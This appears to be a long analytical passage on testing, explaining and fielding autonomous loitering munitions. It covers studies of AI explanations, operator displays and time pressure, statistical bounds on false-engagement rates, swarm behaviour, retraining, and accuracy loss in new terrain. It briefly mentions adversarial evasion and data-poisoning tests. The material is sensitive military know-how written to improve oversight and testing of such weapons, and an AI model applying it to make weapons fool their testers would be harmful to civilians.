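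The analogy with a dog handler works better for a reconnaissance drone that flies every day than for the loitering munitions that hunt tanks. A handler learns from thousands of the dog's reactions, but a loitering munition destroys itself in its first strike, and its commander may see only a few live launches in a career. Unlike experience with one dog, experience with one munition carries over to every copy running the same software. But an update can change how all the copies behave overnight, in ways the commander has never seen.

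Kovite (2019), a lawyer and US Army Reserve officer, argues in *I, Black Box* that explanations would help users. She compares the problem to satellite navigation. Drivers who ignore the suggested route don't know whether they or the system are wrong, and would choose better if the system could explain its route. Mohan describes an image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark that happened to appear on the horse pictures. Its answers would have looked sound to anyone who saw only those pictures. On this view, users who don't know the reasons for a correct answer can't tell whether it was luck.

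Kovite adds that people are poor at explaining themselves. In one experiment, researchers asked participants which of two women in photographs they found more attractive, then secretly swapped the pictures and asked them to justify their choice. Participants noticed only a quarter of the swaps, and those who missed them readily explained a choice they had not made. Kovite hopes machines can do better, but her evidence is also a reason for caution about machines, because the most convincing explanation of an output may have little to do with what caused it.

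### A recogniser that goes by the ground

Suppose the recogniser has learned to classify vehicles only by the ground under them, so that anything on open ground is a tank and anything on tarmac is something else. The testers used 100 tanks, 95 of them on open ground, and 100 other vehicles, 95 of them on tarmac. The recogniser therefore got 190 of the 200 right, and the testers reported an accuracy of 95 per cent. On the night of the attack, ten tanks and 20 cars are driving along a tarmac road, and 30 tractors and harvesters are working in the fields. The munitions strike all 30 farm machines and none of the tanks or cars.

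Every correct answer in the trials was lucky and the commander had no way of knowing it, which seems to show that users need reasons. But the testers could have found the fault without any explanation by sorting their results by type of ground, because the recogniser misidentified all five tanks on tarmac and all five of the other vehicles on open ground. An explanation would still have helped the testers here, as Wood would expect. They could have sorted the results in hundreds of ways, and heatmaps that marked the ground in picture after picture would have given them a reason to try this one.

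An explanation of a single output would have done little for the people carrying out the attack, because nobody reviews the tank hunters' classifications. If an operator could stop a strike, a heatmap highlighting the ground under a harvester might raise doubts, but looking at the harvester itself would be quicker. If the recogniser picks out a real tank because of the grass, the munition still hits a tank, but the same error could lead it to misidentify the next vehicle.

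The commander needed one sentence: "It goes by the ground more than by the vehicle." That outline of the mechanism would have allowed the commander to predict strikes on harvesters even though nobody had tested one. Wood accepts that knowing why a system makes certain decisions might help soldiers learn more quickly when to use it. This seems more important for learned recognisers than he allows, because nobody can list all their failures, and an outline of the mechanism is one of the few guides a commander has to untested cases. The outline may be wrong, however, so the testers should check it by putting a tank on tarmac and a harvester on grass.

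The commander and the legal adviser need a general understanding of how the weapon behaves and how it works. The operator needs to know its behaviour in more detail, including how it appears on the screen, and enough about how it works to notice when conditions no longer suit the weapon. The maintainer needs to know in outline how the sensors feed the recogniser, to judge which repairs matter. Developers and investigators need to be able to explain individual outputs, so the maintainer has to preserve the records they need to do this.

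### Experiments on explanations

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether seeing how a model works helps people use it. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple statistical model. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and predictions. Some also saw the model's formula, which used either two or eight features of the apartment, while others saw only the predictions.

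In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. The researchers then showed everyone a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment with 750 new participants gave the same result. In the fourth experiment, the researchers told some participants that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. The researchers suspect the formula had overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the odd combination of rooms.

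Predicting a model's output and catching its mistakes are therefore separate abilities, and a knowledge requirement should cover both. The warning about unusual apartments suggests that weapons could also alert operators when a vehicle is unlike anything in the trials. The alert would help only with differences the software can detect.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies that found explanations helpful had used an AI much better than the people it advised. In one of them, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time and the AI did so 87 per cent of the time. With the AI's help, people reached about 75 per cent, which was still worse than the AI alone. An explanation that merely persuades people to agree with the AI will look helpful in such a study.

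Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as their participants. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 per cent. When the researchers also highlighted the words behind the AI's answer, accuracy was not significantly different, at 88 per cent. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Explanations written by a person did not significantly improve accuracy either.

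The book reviews were a partial exception. Most people could see the AI's mistakes in them, and highlighting the words behind its answer improved their accuracy by 5 per cent on the cases it got wrong. An operator with a clear picture of a bus might benefit in the same way, but one looking at a blurred shape at night probably would not.

People are also poor judges of whether an explanation has helped them. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested whether five explanation methods helped people predict a model's behaviour. It found clear improvements in only two cases, and users' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones worked. An armed force should therefore not choose an explanation tool just because its operators like it.

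These experiments are fairly old, and their participants were civilians judging reviews and apartments in complete safety. Later studies have used tasks closer to military ones, in which people choose an uncrewed vehicle for a mission with recommendations from an automated adviser. Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) found that showing more of the reasoning behind the advice made people use it more accurately and reach correct decisions faster. But in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, more information did not improve accuracy, and people checked the advice less often. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let participants choose how much to see. Participants chose the fuller display on 41 per cent of missions and were no more accurate for having the choice. The fuller display did not improve accuracy in that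 experiment even when everyone had to use it, but it did when the researchers pooled the results with those of their earlier studies.

Together, these studies suggest that showing the reasoning has a modest benefit, which a single experiment can easily miss. The results may be better than those of Bansal and colleagues because people can check advice about vehicles against facts on the screen. A claim that a dark shape is a tank is much harder to check.

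### What a display should show

Chen and colleagues divide what an operator might see into three levels. Level 1 covers what the system is doing and plans to do, level 2 covers its reasons and the constraints on it, and level 3 covers what it predicts will happen, including the chance of success and how uncertain that is. They adapted these levels from a theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, understand it and predict what will happen next.

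For a version of the tank hunters that an operator can stop, level 1 would show the selected vehicle, the munition's position and the seconds until impact. Level 2 would show what the recogniser responded to, and whether testers had tried it on that kind of vehicle in similar conditions. Level 3 would show the predicted point of impact, any houses within reach of the blast, and the chance that the vehicle is not a tank.

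A recogniser's confidence score is not automatically a probability. Bansal and colleagues found that their AI's scores were a poor guide to how often it was right, and had to correct them before using them. They call this a common problem with neural networks. If the operator's screen shows a score of 0.95 for a tank, about 95 in 100 vehicles given that score should be tanks. If nobody has checked this, it would be better to leave the number off the display.

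Chen and colleagues stress that such a display is not meant to increase people's trust in the system. If the system is unreliable, a good display should reduce their trust in it, so that they accept its correct suggestions and override the wrong ones.

Mercado and colleagues tested displays of this kind in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles, while a software agent recommended a main plan and a backup for each mission. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The agent was wrong on three of every eight because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Participants performed better and trusted the agent more as the display showed more, and their workload and response times did not increase. According to Bhaskara, trust rose only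 when the display included uncertainty.

This is encouraging for weapons, because an operator may also have information that the software lacks, for example that refugees are using a road. But people using an agent that is wrong on three missions out of eight have constant reminders to check it. If a recogniser is wrong about only one vehicle in a hundred, its operator has few such reminders and may have stopped checking by the time an error matters.

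Adding information doesn't always help, either. Bhaskara reviewed five experiments, including this one, and found that showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but that further information made it worse in some of them. Operators' preferences are a doubtful guide here too. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), a separate evaluation, found that people performed better when the display showed uncertainty, but seemed to find it less usable.

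### When there is too little time to read

Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only levels 1 and 3, the proposed action and its expected result. For the tank hunters, that might be a picture of the vehicle, a countdown and a warning that a house is nearby. The reasons can go into the record for investigators.

People need time to check even a short display. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject each piece of automated advice about which vehicle to send. Participants caught fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds.

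If ten munitions each select a vehicle within the same half minute, and the operator needs 12 seconds to check one, the operator can check only two. The other eight strikes go ahead unchecked, however well designed the screen is. The commander could launch fewer munitions at once or space out their attacks. The designers could also make each munition wait for the operator's consent, so that unchecked targets are not struck, but the munitions would then no longer be autonomous weapons in the sense used here.

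The operator can stop every munition with a single command much faster than they can judge each vehicle, but they need to know beforehand when to use it. The commander can set simple triggers, such as any strike on a farm vehicle or any sign of civilians on the road. The entry on stopping the weapon should also state how many strikes a minute this operator can check, measured in rehearsal. If the commander expects more strikes than that, the legal adviser should assess the extra ones as though nobody were checking them.

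## Measuring how predictable the weapon is

The commander's forecast of three strikes on tractors was based on 12 mistakes in a trial of 80, an error rate of 15 per cent. But that result is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 8 to 25 per cent, so the expected number of strikes could be below two or nearly five. The commander needs to know this range as well as the 15 per cent estimate.

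An average error rate measures how reliable a weapon is, but not how predictable it is. Suppose testers show two recognisers the same number of civilian vehicles in each of ten districts. The first mistakes 2 per cent of them for tanks in every district. The second makes no mistakes in nine districts and mistakes 20 per cent in the tenth. Both average 2 per cent, but a commander about to enter an eleventh district can make a useful forecast only for the first, at least until someone finds out what was different about the tenth district. Testers can measure predictability by writing down what they expect before each round of trials and then counting how often they were right. If their forecasts keep failing, they do not yet understand the weapon, even if its average error rate is low.

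### Defining the failure

Testers have to decide what to count before they start. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of systems that use AI, defines three common measures. Accuracy is the percentage of classifications that are correct. Precision is the share of the vehicles classified as tanks that really are tanks, and recall is the share of real tanks that the recogniser finds. The commander most needs to know what share of civilian vehicles the munitions would strike, which none of these measures provides.

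Precision can be especially misleading because it depends on the mix of vehicles present. Suppose a recogniser finds 90 per cent of tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks. In a trial with 100 of each, it would label 90 tanks and one civilian vehicle as tanks, a precision of about 99 per cent. In an area with ten tanks and 300 civilian vehicles, the same software would label nine tanks and three civilian vehicles as tanks, and its precision would fall to 75 per cent. CNAS (2025) says more generally that technical measures of a module may not correlate directly with how the system performs in operations.

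The error rate also depends on whether mistakes are counted per scan or per vehicle. The tank hunters scan each vehicle once, but a munition that circles over a road might scan the same lorry 50 times. If the error rate is 0.1 per cent per scan and the scans are independent, the chance of at least one mistake about that lorry is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or nearly 5 per cent, though a manufacturer could truthfully advertise the rate per scan.

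Developers can reduce false engagements by raising the minimum score that counts as a match, but the weapon will then miss more tanks. Testers should therefore set that score before the trial and report both kinds of error. They should also write down beforehand what error rate they would accept, because people who have already spent the money can find almost any result acceptable.

### Choosing the conditions

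According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), an autonomous system could easily meet billions or trillions of combinations of conditions. The guidebook lists conditions such as the angle of the sun, vegetation, snow, wildlife, bystanders and enemy actions. Ten factors with eight settings each give 8¹⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion. At one trial a minute, testing them all would take about 2,000 years.

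Testers can do much better by choosing combinations deliberately. For those ten factors, fewer than 100 trials are enough to test every pair of settings together at least once. Testers would then learn whether the recogniser fails on tarpaulins in low sun, but they might still miss a failure that occurs only with tarpaulins, low sun and a wet road together.

Trials chosen this way are good for finding failures but bad for estimating the failure rate, because they give a rare combination as much weight as a common one. To estimate that rate, testers need a random sample of the vehicles and conditions the weapon will meet. They have to run both kinds of trial and keep the results separate.

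Testers also have to withhold some of the test pictures from the developers. The Department of Defense requires an independent test dataset that the developers never see and that shares nothing with the training data. It must include both familiar and new kinds of examples. Without such a dataset, the developers could correct each mistake the testers found, and the next test would measure only whether they had corrected those mistakes.

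### Simulation, live trials and proof

In a simulation, testers can run the recogniser on thousands of artificial scenes, including ones too dangerous to stage. The Department of Defense recommends using the weapon's exact software in the simulation where practical. It also describes automatic domain randomisation, in which a computer randomly varies the light, weather, terrain and sensor noise, producing situations the testers might never have thought of.

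But a simulation contains only what its builders put into it. If they left dust out of their model of the harvesters, no number of runs will show how dust affects the recogniser. The department therefore treats simulation as a complement to live trials, not a replacement, and advises testers to check how well the two agree in their spread as well as their average. Testers should also compare the results case by case. Suppose the recogniser misidentifies two of 100 vehicles in the simulation and two of the same 100 on the test range. If they are different vehicles, the simulation has probably not reproduced whatever causes the errors, even though the error rates match.

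In a live trial, the munition's camera films real vehicles through real air, so the trial can include things that nobody thought to model. Live trials are expensive, but testers can test the recogniser without firing anything. They could mount the munition's camera and computer on a light aircraft, fly over ordinary traffic, and record which vehicles the munition would have struck. They would still need some complete launches, because parts that work well separately can fail together. For example, a recogniser that did well on a steady aircraft might do badly on a small munition that shakes in the wind.

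Formal verification proves mathematically that a design has a stated property. In model checking, for example, a program searches every state of a simplified model of the system for one that breaks a rule. Engineers might prove, more firmly than any number of trials could, that the tank hunters' software never starts a dive when the munition's calculated position is outside the boundary or after receiving a stop command.

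However, the proof covers only the position the munition calculates. If the enemy transmits false navigation signals that shift that position by 500 metres, the munition could dive on a village outside the boundary without breaking the proven rule. Nobody can prove that the recogniser identifies tanks correctly either, because nobody can define a tank's appearance mathematically. Engineers can sometimes prove that small changes to one picture will not alter its classification, which is useful but guarantees much less than correct identification. The Department of Defense accepts that formal verification may not suit complex interactions with the physical world and becomes expensive for large systems.

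Engineers can make more use of proof by having a simple program supervise the complicated one, which the department calls runtime assurance. The supervising program monitors the weapon and can put it into a safe state. For example, it might abort any dive that would end within 200 metres of a mapped house, whatever score the recogniser gave the vehicle. Engineers can verify this rule without understanding the neural network, but the rule protects only the houses on the map.

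### Searching for the worst cases

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare failures, so testers also need to look for them deliberately. One method is to search a simulation for places where a small change in conditions produces a large change in the output. Suppose the weapon gives a simulated harvester a score of 0.3 for "tank" from a height of 400 metres and 0.9 from 350 metres. The testers then know to fly the aircraft between those heights. They can also feed the weapon bad inputs, such as a frozen camera image, to see whether it fails safely.

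In adversarial testing, a team plays the enemy. The Department of Defense requires realistic survivability tests to include evasion, in which the attacker deceives the system into giving wrong results, and data poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the data used to train or test it. To test evasion, the team might try patterns of paint, wooden frames, or a harvester parked beside a burning tyre.

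This kind of search can show that a failure exists but not how common it is. If the team finds 12 ways to make the weapon mistake a lorry for a tank, the testers must leave those 12 out of the error rate, since the team selected them for causing errors. Finding none is weak evidence of safety, because the team had only a fortnight and a real enemy may have different ideas and months to try them.

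### What 300 vehicles can show

Suppose testers present 300 civilian vehicles, drawn at random from the traffic they expect, and the recogniser mistakes none of them for a tank. This does not mean that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the presentations are independent, the chance of 300 correct answers is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The testers want to know how high *p* could be before such a clean result became very unlikely, say less than a 5 per cent chance. They solve

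(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

and get *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1 per cent. This is the 95 per cent upper bound. A good approximation for any clean trial is three divided by the number of presentations.

The 95 per cent means that if the recogniser's true error rate were above 1 per cent, a trial with no errors would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that this recogniser's error rate is below 1 per cent, because that probability also depends on how good such recognisers usually are. Bayesian statistics can combine the trial results with that earlier knowledge, and the Department of Defense recommends this, but the answer is then only as reliable as the earlier knowledge.

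A bound of 1 per cent isn't very reassuring, because it allows for three expected strikes on civilian vehicles if 300 are on the roads. To show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, the testers would need about 2,995 presentations without an error, since ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 is 2,994.2. Even at 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one strike among the 300 vehicles would be 26 per cent.

A test that allows no errors can also fail good weapons. A recogniser with a true error rate of 0.05 per cent, half the permitted maximum, would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 presentations without an error. The testers could allow one error if they raised the number of presentations to about 4,740. They must choose the plan in advance, because otherwise they could keep adding vehicles and stop when the results happened to look good.

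Suppose the recogniser makes three errors in 300. The observed error rate is 1 per cent, and the two-sided 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 per cent. With 300 vehicles on the roads, the expected number of mistaken strikes could be anywhere from less than one to nearly nine. Testers who report only "1 per cent" leave out the range the commander needs for a cautious estimate.

Repeated attempts also weaken the result. A recogniser with a true error rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of identifying 300 vehicles without a mistake. If the developers submit 20 versions with that same error rate, and each is tested on 300 fresh vehicles, the chance that at least one passes is about 63 per cent. A test report should therefore include how many versions failed before this one passed.

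### Repeated views and untested vehicles

The calculation assumes that the presentations are independent, meaning that getting one right doesn't make the recogniser more likely to get the next one right. Ten pictures of the same tractor break this assumption. They all show the same outline, paint and trailer, so if the recogniser gets the first picture right, it will probably get the other nine right.

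If the testers filmed 30 vehicles ten times each, their 300 pictures may give much less information than pictures of 300 different vehicles would. In the extreme case, the recogniser gets either all ten pictures of a vehicle right or all ten wrong. The trial then amounts to 30 presentations, and the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

Real trials usually fall somewhere in between. Statisticians estimate the effective number of presentations as

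*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of pictures, *m* is the number of each vehicle, and *ρ* is the correlation between results for the same vehicle, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. With *ρ* at 0.5, the 300 pictures are worth about 55 independent ones and the bound is about 5 per cent. Unfortunately, a trial without errors gives no information about *ρ*, because every result was the same. The testers have to take it from earlier trials that did include errors, or else count vehicles instead of pictures. Vehicles of the same model, or filmed on the same afternoon, raise the same problem in a milder form.

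The bound also covers only the kinds of vehicle and conditions the testers sampled. If they drew 300 cars, lorries and buses from summer traffic, the result does not apply to combine harvesters, and adding another 10,000 cars would not change that. For each attack, somebody has to judge separately whether the sample resembles the local traffic.

### What the average hides

Suppose 15 of the 300 vehicles were buses. The recogniser identified all 15 correctly, but the upper bound on the error rate for buses alone is 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or about 18 per cent. Someone who reads only the overall result could easily believe that the testers had shown this rate to be below 1 per cent.

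Some mistakes do much more harm than others, but an overall error rate counts them equally. A recogniser that mistakes three empty trailers for tanks has the same error rate as one that mistakes three full buses for tanks. Testers should therefore report results separately for each kind of vehicle and include extra buses and ambulances in the tests. When they calculate the overall rate, they can weight the buses and ambulances down to their actual share of the traffic.

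Some failures are too rare to measure by testing before fielding. Showing that an error occurs less than once in 100,000 presentations would take about 300,000 presentations without an error. The Department of Defense accepts that complete testing before fielding is often impossible and that many failures with severe consequences are very rare. It recommends continuing to monitor and test systems after units receive them. That is sensible for most equipment, but units may discover a weapon's error because it has hit a civilian bus. They could gather much of the same evidence more safely by flying the recogniser without a warhead.

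#### Swarms

Weapons that act together can fail in ways that none of them would alone. The Department of Defense calls this emergent behaviour, meaning unexpected patterns that arise when simple components interact, and requires testers to characterise it.

Trials of a single munition with plenty of tanks to find won't show how a group behaves when there are too few tanks. Suppose the designers don't want two munitions to strike the same tank, so once one munition has claimed a vehicle, the others move on to the best remaining match. To avoid wasting munitions, the designers also lower the score needed for a match as the batteries run down. Each rule is reasonable, but if ten munitions meet six tanks, four will be left circling, and as their batteries drain they'll strike whatever else looks most like a tank.

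Requiring several munitions to agree before a strike may also do little to reduce errors, because they all run the same recogniser. If one misidentifies a tarpaulin, the others may too. Three munitions with error rates of 1 per cent each would all be wrong together only once in a million cases if their errors were independent, but with a shared recogniser the rate could be close to 1 per cent.

Testers have to fly a whole swarm to measure how it behaves. If ten munitions can each be in one of five states, such as searching, diving or waiting out a lost link, the group has about 9.8 million possible combinations of states, not counting the munitions' positions. Each flight of the whole swarm counts as one test, so thirty flights without a false engagement would leave an upper bound of 9.5 per cent on the probability of a false engagement per flight. Measuring such probabilities will be costly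 for a large swarm. Designers could reduce the cost by limiting how the munitions interact, for example by assigning each its own stretch of road.

#### An enemy who adapts

All of these bounds assume the next vehicle comes from the same population as the ones in the trial, and an enemy can deliberately violate that assumption. Suppose some pattern of mud and shadow makes the recogniser mistake a lorry for a tank, and the pattern occurs by chance on one lorry in 10,000. It would cause few errors in ordinary traffic. But an enemy who discovered the pattern could paint it on every lorry they left by the roadside to draw munitions away from their tanks, and the error rate for those lorries could approach 100 per cent.

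No sample size protects against an enemy who tries to fool the weapon, because the enemy doesn't choose tricks at random. Adversarial testing, in which a team plays the enemy, helps, but its results go out of date as the real enemy learns. A test report should therefore say which tricks the team tried and when.

### Official guidance and published results

American guidance on testing these systems is now quite detailed. The 2024 manual covers operational testing, in which testers try a system in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and the autonomous systems guidebook, issued later that year, cover testing during development.

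Carrying out this guidance is harder. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that the Pentagon's operational test office found its testers short of suitable facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against technologies such as AI. In December 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon's test policies were not fully consistent with leading practices, which include involving testers early, testing repeatedly as a product develops, and asking users for feedback throughout (*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, 2025).

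Published results for live weapons often come from only a few firings. FlightGlobal reports that in the 2025 financial year, testers fired a new American radar-homing missile, the AARGM-ER, against simulated air defences three times, and only one test succeeded. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a success rate of one in three runs from about 1 to 91 per cent. The result is a good reason to look for faults, but it is almost worthless as an estimate of how often the missile will work. The test office had already reported delays while the programme dealt with problems. Testers will always make few complete launches of an expensive munition, so they have to judge its reliability largely from tests of its parts and from simulations that the launches help to check.

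There is also pressure to test faster. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the policy every year. A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense with concerns about a rapid update, and asked how the department would reduce the risks if a revision compressed testing and evaluation. An annual review could help, because guidance on AI dates quickly. But however urgent the war is, 300 presentations without an error support an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the error rate, not 0.1 per cent.

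Pentagon officials also want to rely more on results from the field. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, officials running a new programme for autonomous systems wrote in October 2026 that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems to expand and which to cut. Combat tests a weapon on real terrain against a real enemy, but it is much better at revealing missed tanks than false engagements. A unit soon notices that a tank it attacked is still shooting, but it may never learn that the wreck two kilometres away was a tractor. Unless someone examines every strike, combat records will make the weapon look more discriminating than it is.

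### General-purpose models

Large general-purpose AI models, like those behind chatbots, raise a further difficulty. They can describe pictures, write plans and follow instructions, so an armed force might want one to choose targets. This became a public dispute in early 2026. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic, which develops such models, after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The dispute shows that the question is practical, but it provides no error rates for these models.

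How testable such a model is depends on its task. If it only has to identify whether a picture shows a tank, testers can fix the model version and the wording of the instruction, then show it 300 civilian vehicles. If it mistakes none of them for a tank, the result supports the same 1 per cent bound as it would for any other recogniser. Testers would also need to repeat some pictures, because these models can give different answers to the same input, and check that small changes to the instruction make no difference. High scores on general benchmarks cannot replace these tests, because benchmarks include few pictures of objects the weapon may encounter, such as tarpaulins.

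Testing is much harder when the model has a broader job, such as reading the commander's order, studying the area and deciding what to attack. Nobody can list all the possible inputs, so testers can't draw a random sample of them. If the model made no errors on 300 test orders, that would be encouraging, but the resulting bound on its error rate would apply only to orders like those.

The Department of Defense excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) from its 2024 manual and says it will add them when test procedures mature. On the current evidence, nobody has good grounds to call general-purpose models reliable enough to select targets unsupervised. They may make fewer mistakes than the specialised recognisers, but somebody would have to demonstrate that for the particular job.

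### Updates and retraining

Test results apply only to the version tested. Retraining a neural network can change all of its internal numbers, so a new version that does better on tractors may do worse on buses. The Department of Defense notes that even repeating the training on identical data can produce a different network. The department also tells testers to consider the effects of compressing a network to fit a smaller computer.

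A new version of a weapon can have the same error rate as the old one but make different mistakes. Suppose the old version mistook three vehicles in 300 for tanks, all of them tractors with covered trailers, and the new version also mistakes three, all of them lorries with raised tipper bodies. The error rate is still 1 per cent, but a commander who keeps the munitions away from tractors will no longer prevent the mistakes.

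Directive 3000.09, as quoted in the Department of Defense's guidebook, requires appropriate testing of any change made after the first operational tests, to check that critical safety features have not degraded. If a change creates a new operating state, testers must characterise how the weapon behaves in it. If a change alters the rules for moving between states, such as from searching to diving, they may have to repeat the operational tests for the whole system.

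For the tank hunters, a reasonable plan might be:

| Change | What could go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained recogniser | Any error rate may change, for any kind of vehicle | The full random sample with pictures the developers have not seen, and every known worst case |
| Different score for a match | More false engagements, or more missed tanks | Both error rates, first from scores stored in earlier trials and then on fresh vehicles |
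| New camera | Pictures differ from those in training | Live trials over real traffic |
| Compressed copy of the same network | Small differences in output | A comparison of both copies on stored pictures |
| New rule for sharing targets | Munitions interact in new ways | Flights with the whole swarm |
| New boundary software | Strikes outside the area | The formal proof, and trials with false navigation signals |

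Comparing two versions on the same pictures is called differential testing, and it can save testers a lot of work. Suppose a compressed copy of a recogniser gives the same answers as the original on 10,000 independent stored pictures. By the same arithmetic as before, the two probably disagree on less than 0.03 per cent of such pictures, so the copy's error rate is very unlikely to be much higher than the original's. If they disagree on 40 pictures, testers can examine those 40 instead of all 10,000. The method is less helpful for a retrained recogniser, because retraining is meant to change some of the answers.

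A weapon that keeps learning in the field would need to be retested continually. The Department of Defense says that test results for such a system provide only a "snapshot". Its example is a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches, learns to avoid brown surfaces, and may then avoid other brown ground that it needs to cross. The department also warns of catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning eventually replaces nearly all of the original training. If the tank hunters spent a month over roads without any buses, they could lose what they had learned about buses. Developers can avoid this by freezing the network between tested updates.

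Armed forces also need to decide which changes are big enough to require new tests. On 28 September 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memo that addresses this for counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, it bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This sensibly prevents one service from redoing another's work, but people often can't tell whether a change to a learned recogniser creates new risk until they have tested it. It would be safer to treat every retraining as a material change until a comparison on stored pictures suggests otherwise.

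Testers can make these decisions only if they know what has changed. Pentagon software rules that took effect on 8 September 2026 should help. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams using AI to write or test software must record the models, versions and significant datasets involved. They must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions.

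Users also need to hear about the change. The Department of Defense requires test plans to include model cards, which are short documents that describe a model's purpose, how testers evaluated it and where it performs badly. A card is useful to a commander only if it matches the version on the munitions and describes the changes in behaviour. "Improved recognition performance" is too vague to help, and a better notice for the tank hunters would read: "Version 4 mistakes 3 in 80 covered trailers for tanks, down from 12 in 80 in version 3. It also mistakes 6 in 100 lorries with raised tipper bodies for tanks, an error version 3 did not make. Nobody has tested either version on combine harvesters."

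The department also tells testers to support rolling a fielded system back to an earlier version if a new one causes problems. Units will then sometimes have both versions in the same store. If half the munitions in an attack run version 3 and half version 4, the commander has to keep them away from both covered trailers and tippers, so the maintainer should load the same version on all of them before launch.

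## Judging whether the weapon suits the place where it will be used

The testers measured how often the recogniser mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks in the places where they flew it. The commander is sending the same software somewhere else, where it may make more mistakes per civilian vehicle because the light, the crops or the local makes of tractor are different. Even if the error rate stays the same, it may make more mistakes in total because there are many more civilian vehicles. Either change can cause the weapon to strike mostly civilian vehicles, even if it struck mostly tanks elsewhere.

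Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) describes autonomous weapons as systems that apply force to a "what", so where and when they strike depends on the surroundings. Air-defence guns such as Goalkeeper and Phalanx also attack a "what", but they have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns. One reason, according to PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023), is that they are in a static position, which automatically restricts the area in which they operate. Their crews can learn what normally flies past. Weapons that hunt tanks, by contrast, may be over wheat fields one day and over a town a few days later.

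### How much accuracy a change of scene can cost

Some of the clearest recent measurements of how location affects recognition come from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from echoes it collects as the aircraft moves. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a neural network to tell 40 types of civilian vehicle apart, using pictures taken on sandstone and bare soil. The network correctly identified 96.8 per cent of the vehicles in other pictures from the same two places, but only 22.8 per cent in pictures from a factory, a town and a wood.

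To find out why, Shaya repeated the training with parts of every picture blanked out. A network given only the background correctly identified 75.6 per cent of the vehicles on familiar ground, but only 6.9 per cent on new ground. One given only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings reached 30.8 per cent on new ground. The background had therefore caused some of the original network's errors, but removing it raised accuracy on new ground by only eight percentage points. Much of the remaining loss probably came from buildings that hid part of a vehicle and trees whose echoes overlapped the vehicle's.

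The pictures come from *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which compared ten recognition methods. The methods scored between 76 and 96 per cent when the test conditions matched the training, and between 13 and 34 per cent after the change of scene. The best method under matching conditions scored 96.4 per cent, but only 2.7 per cent in the wood, about what guessing would achieve. The same method scored 89.2 per cent when the researchers trained it on one radar frequency band and tested it on another. A commander who knew only that the background or the band had changed could not have predicted which change would sharply reduce accuracy.

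The angle at which the sensor looks down also matters, and it changes as a munition circles and dives. Shaya found that networks trained on a single angle were between 83 and 89 per cent accurate when tested at that angle. With the amount of training data held constant, average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45.

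These results show that a high score on familiar ground is a poor guide to how far the score will fall elsewhere. They do not measure the rate of false engagements. Telling 40 civilian vehicles apart is harder than telling tanks from everything else, and a munition that mistook one van for another would not strike either.

### What else changes in a war

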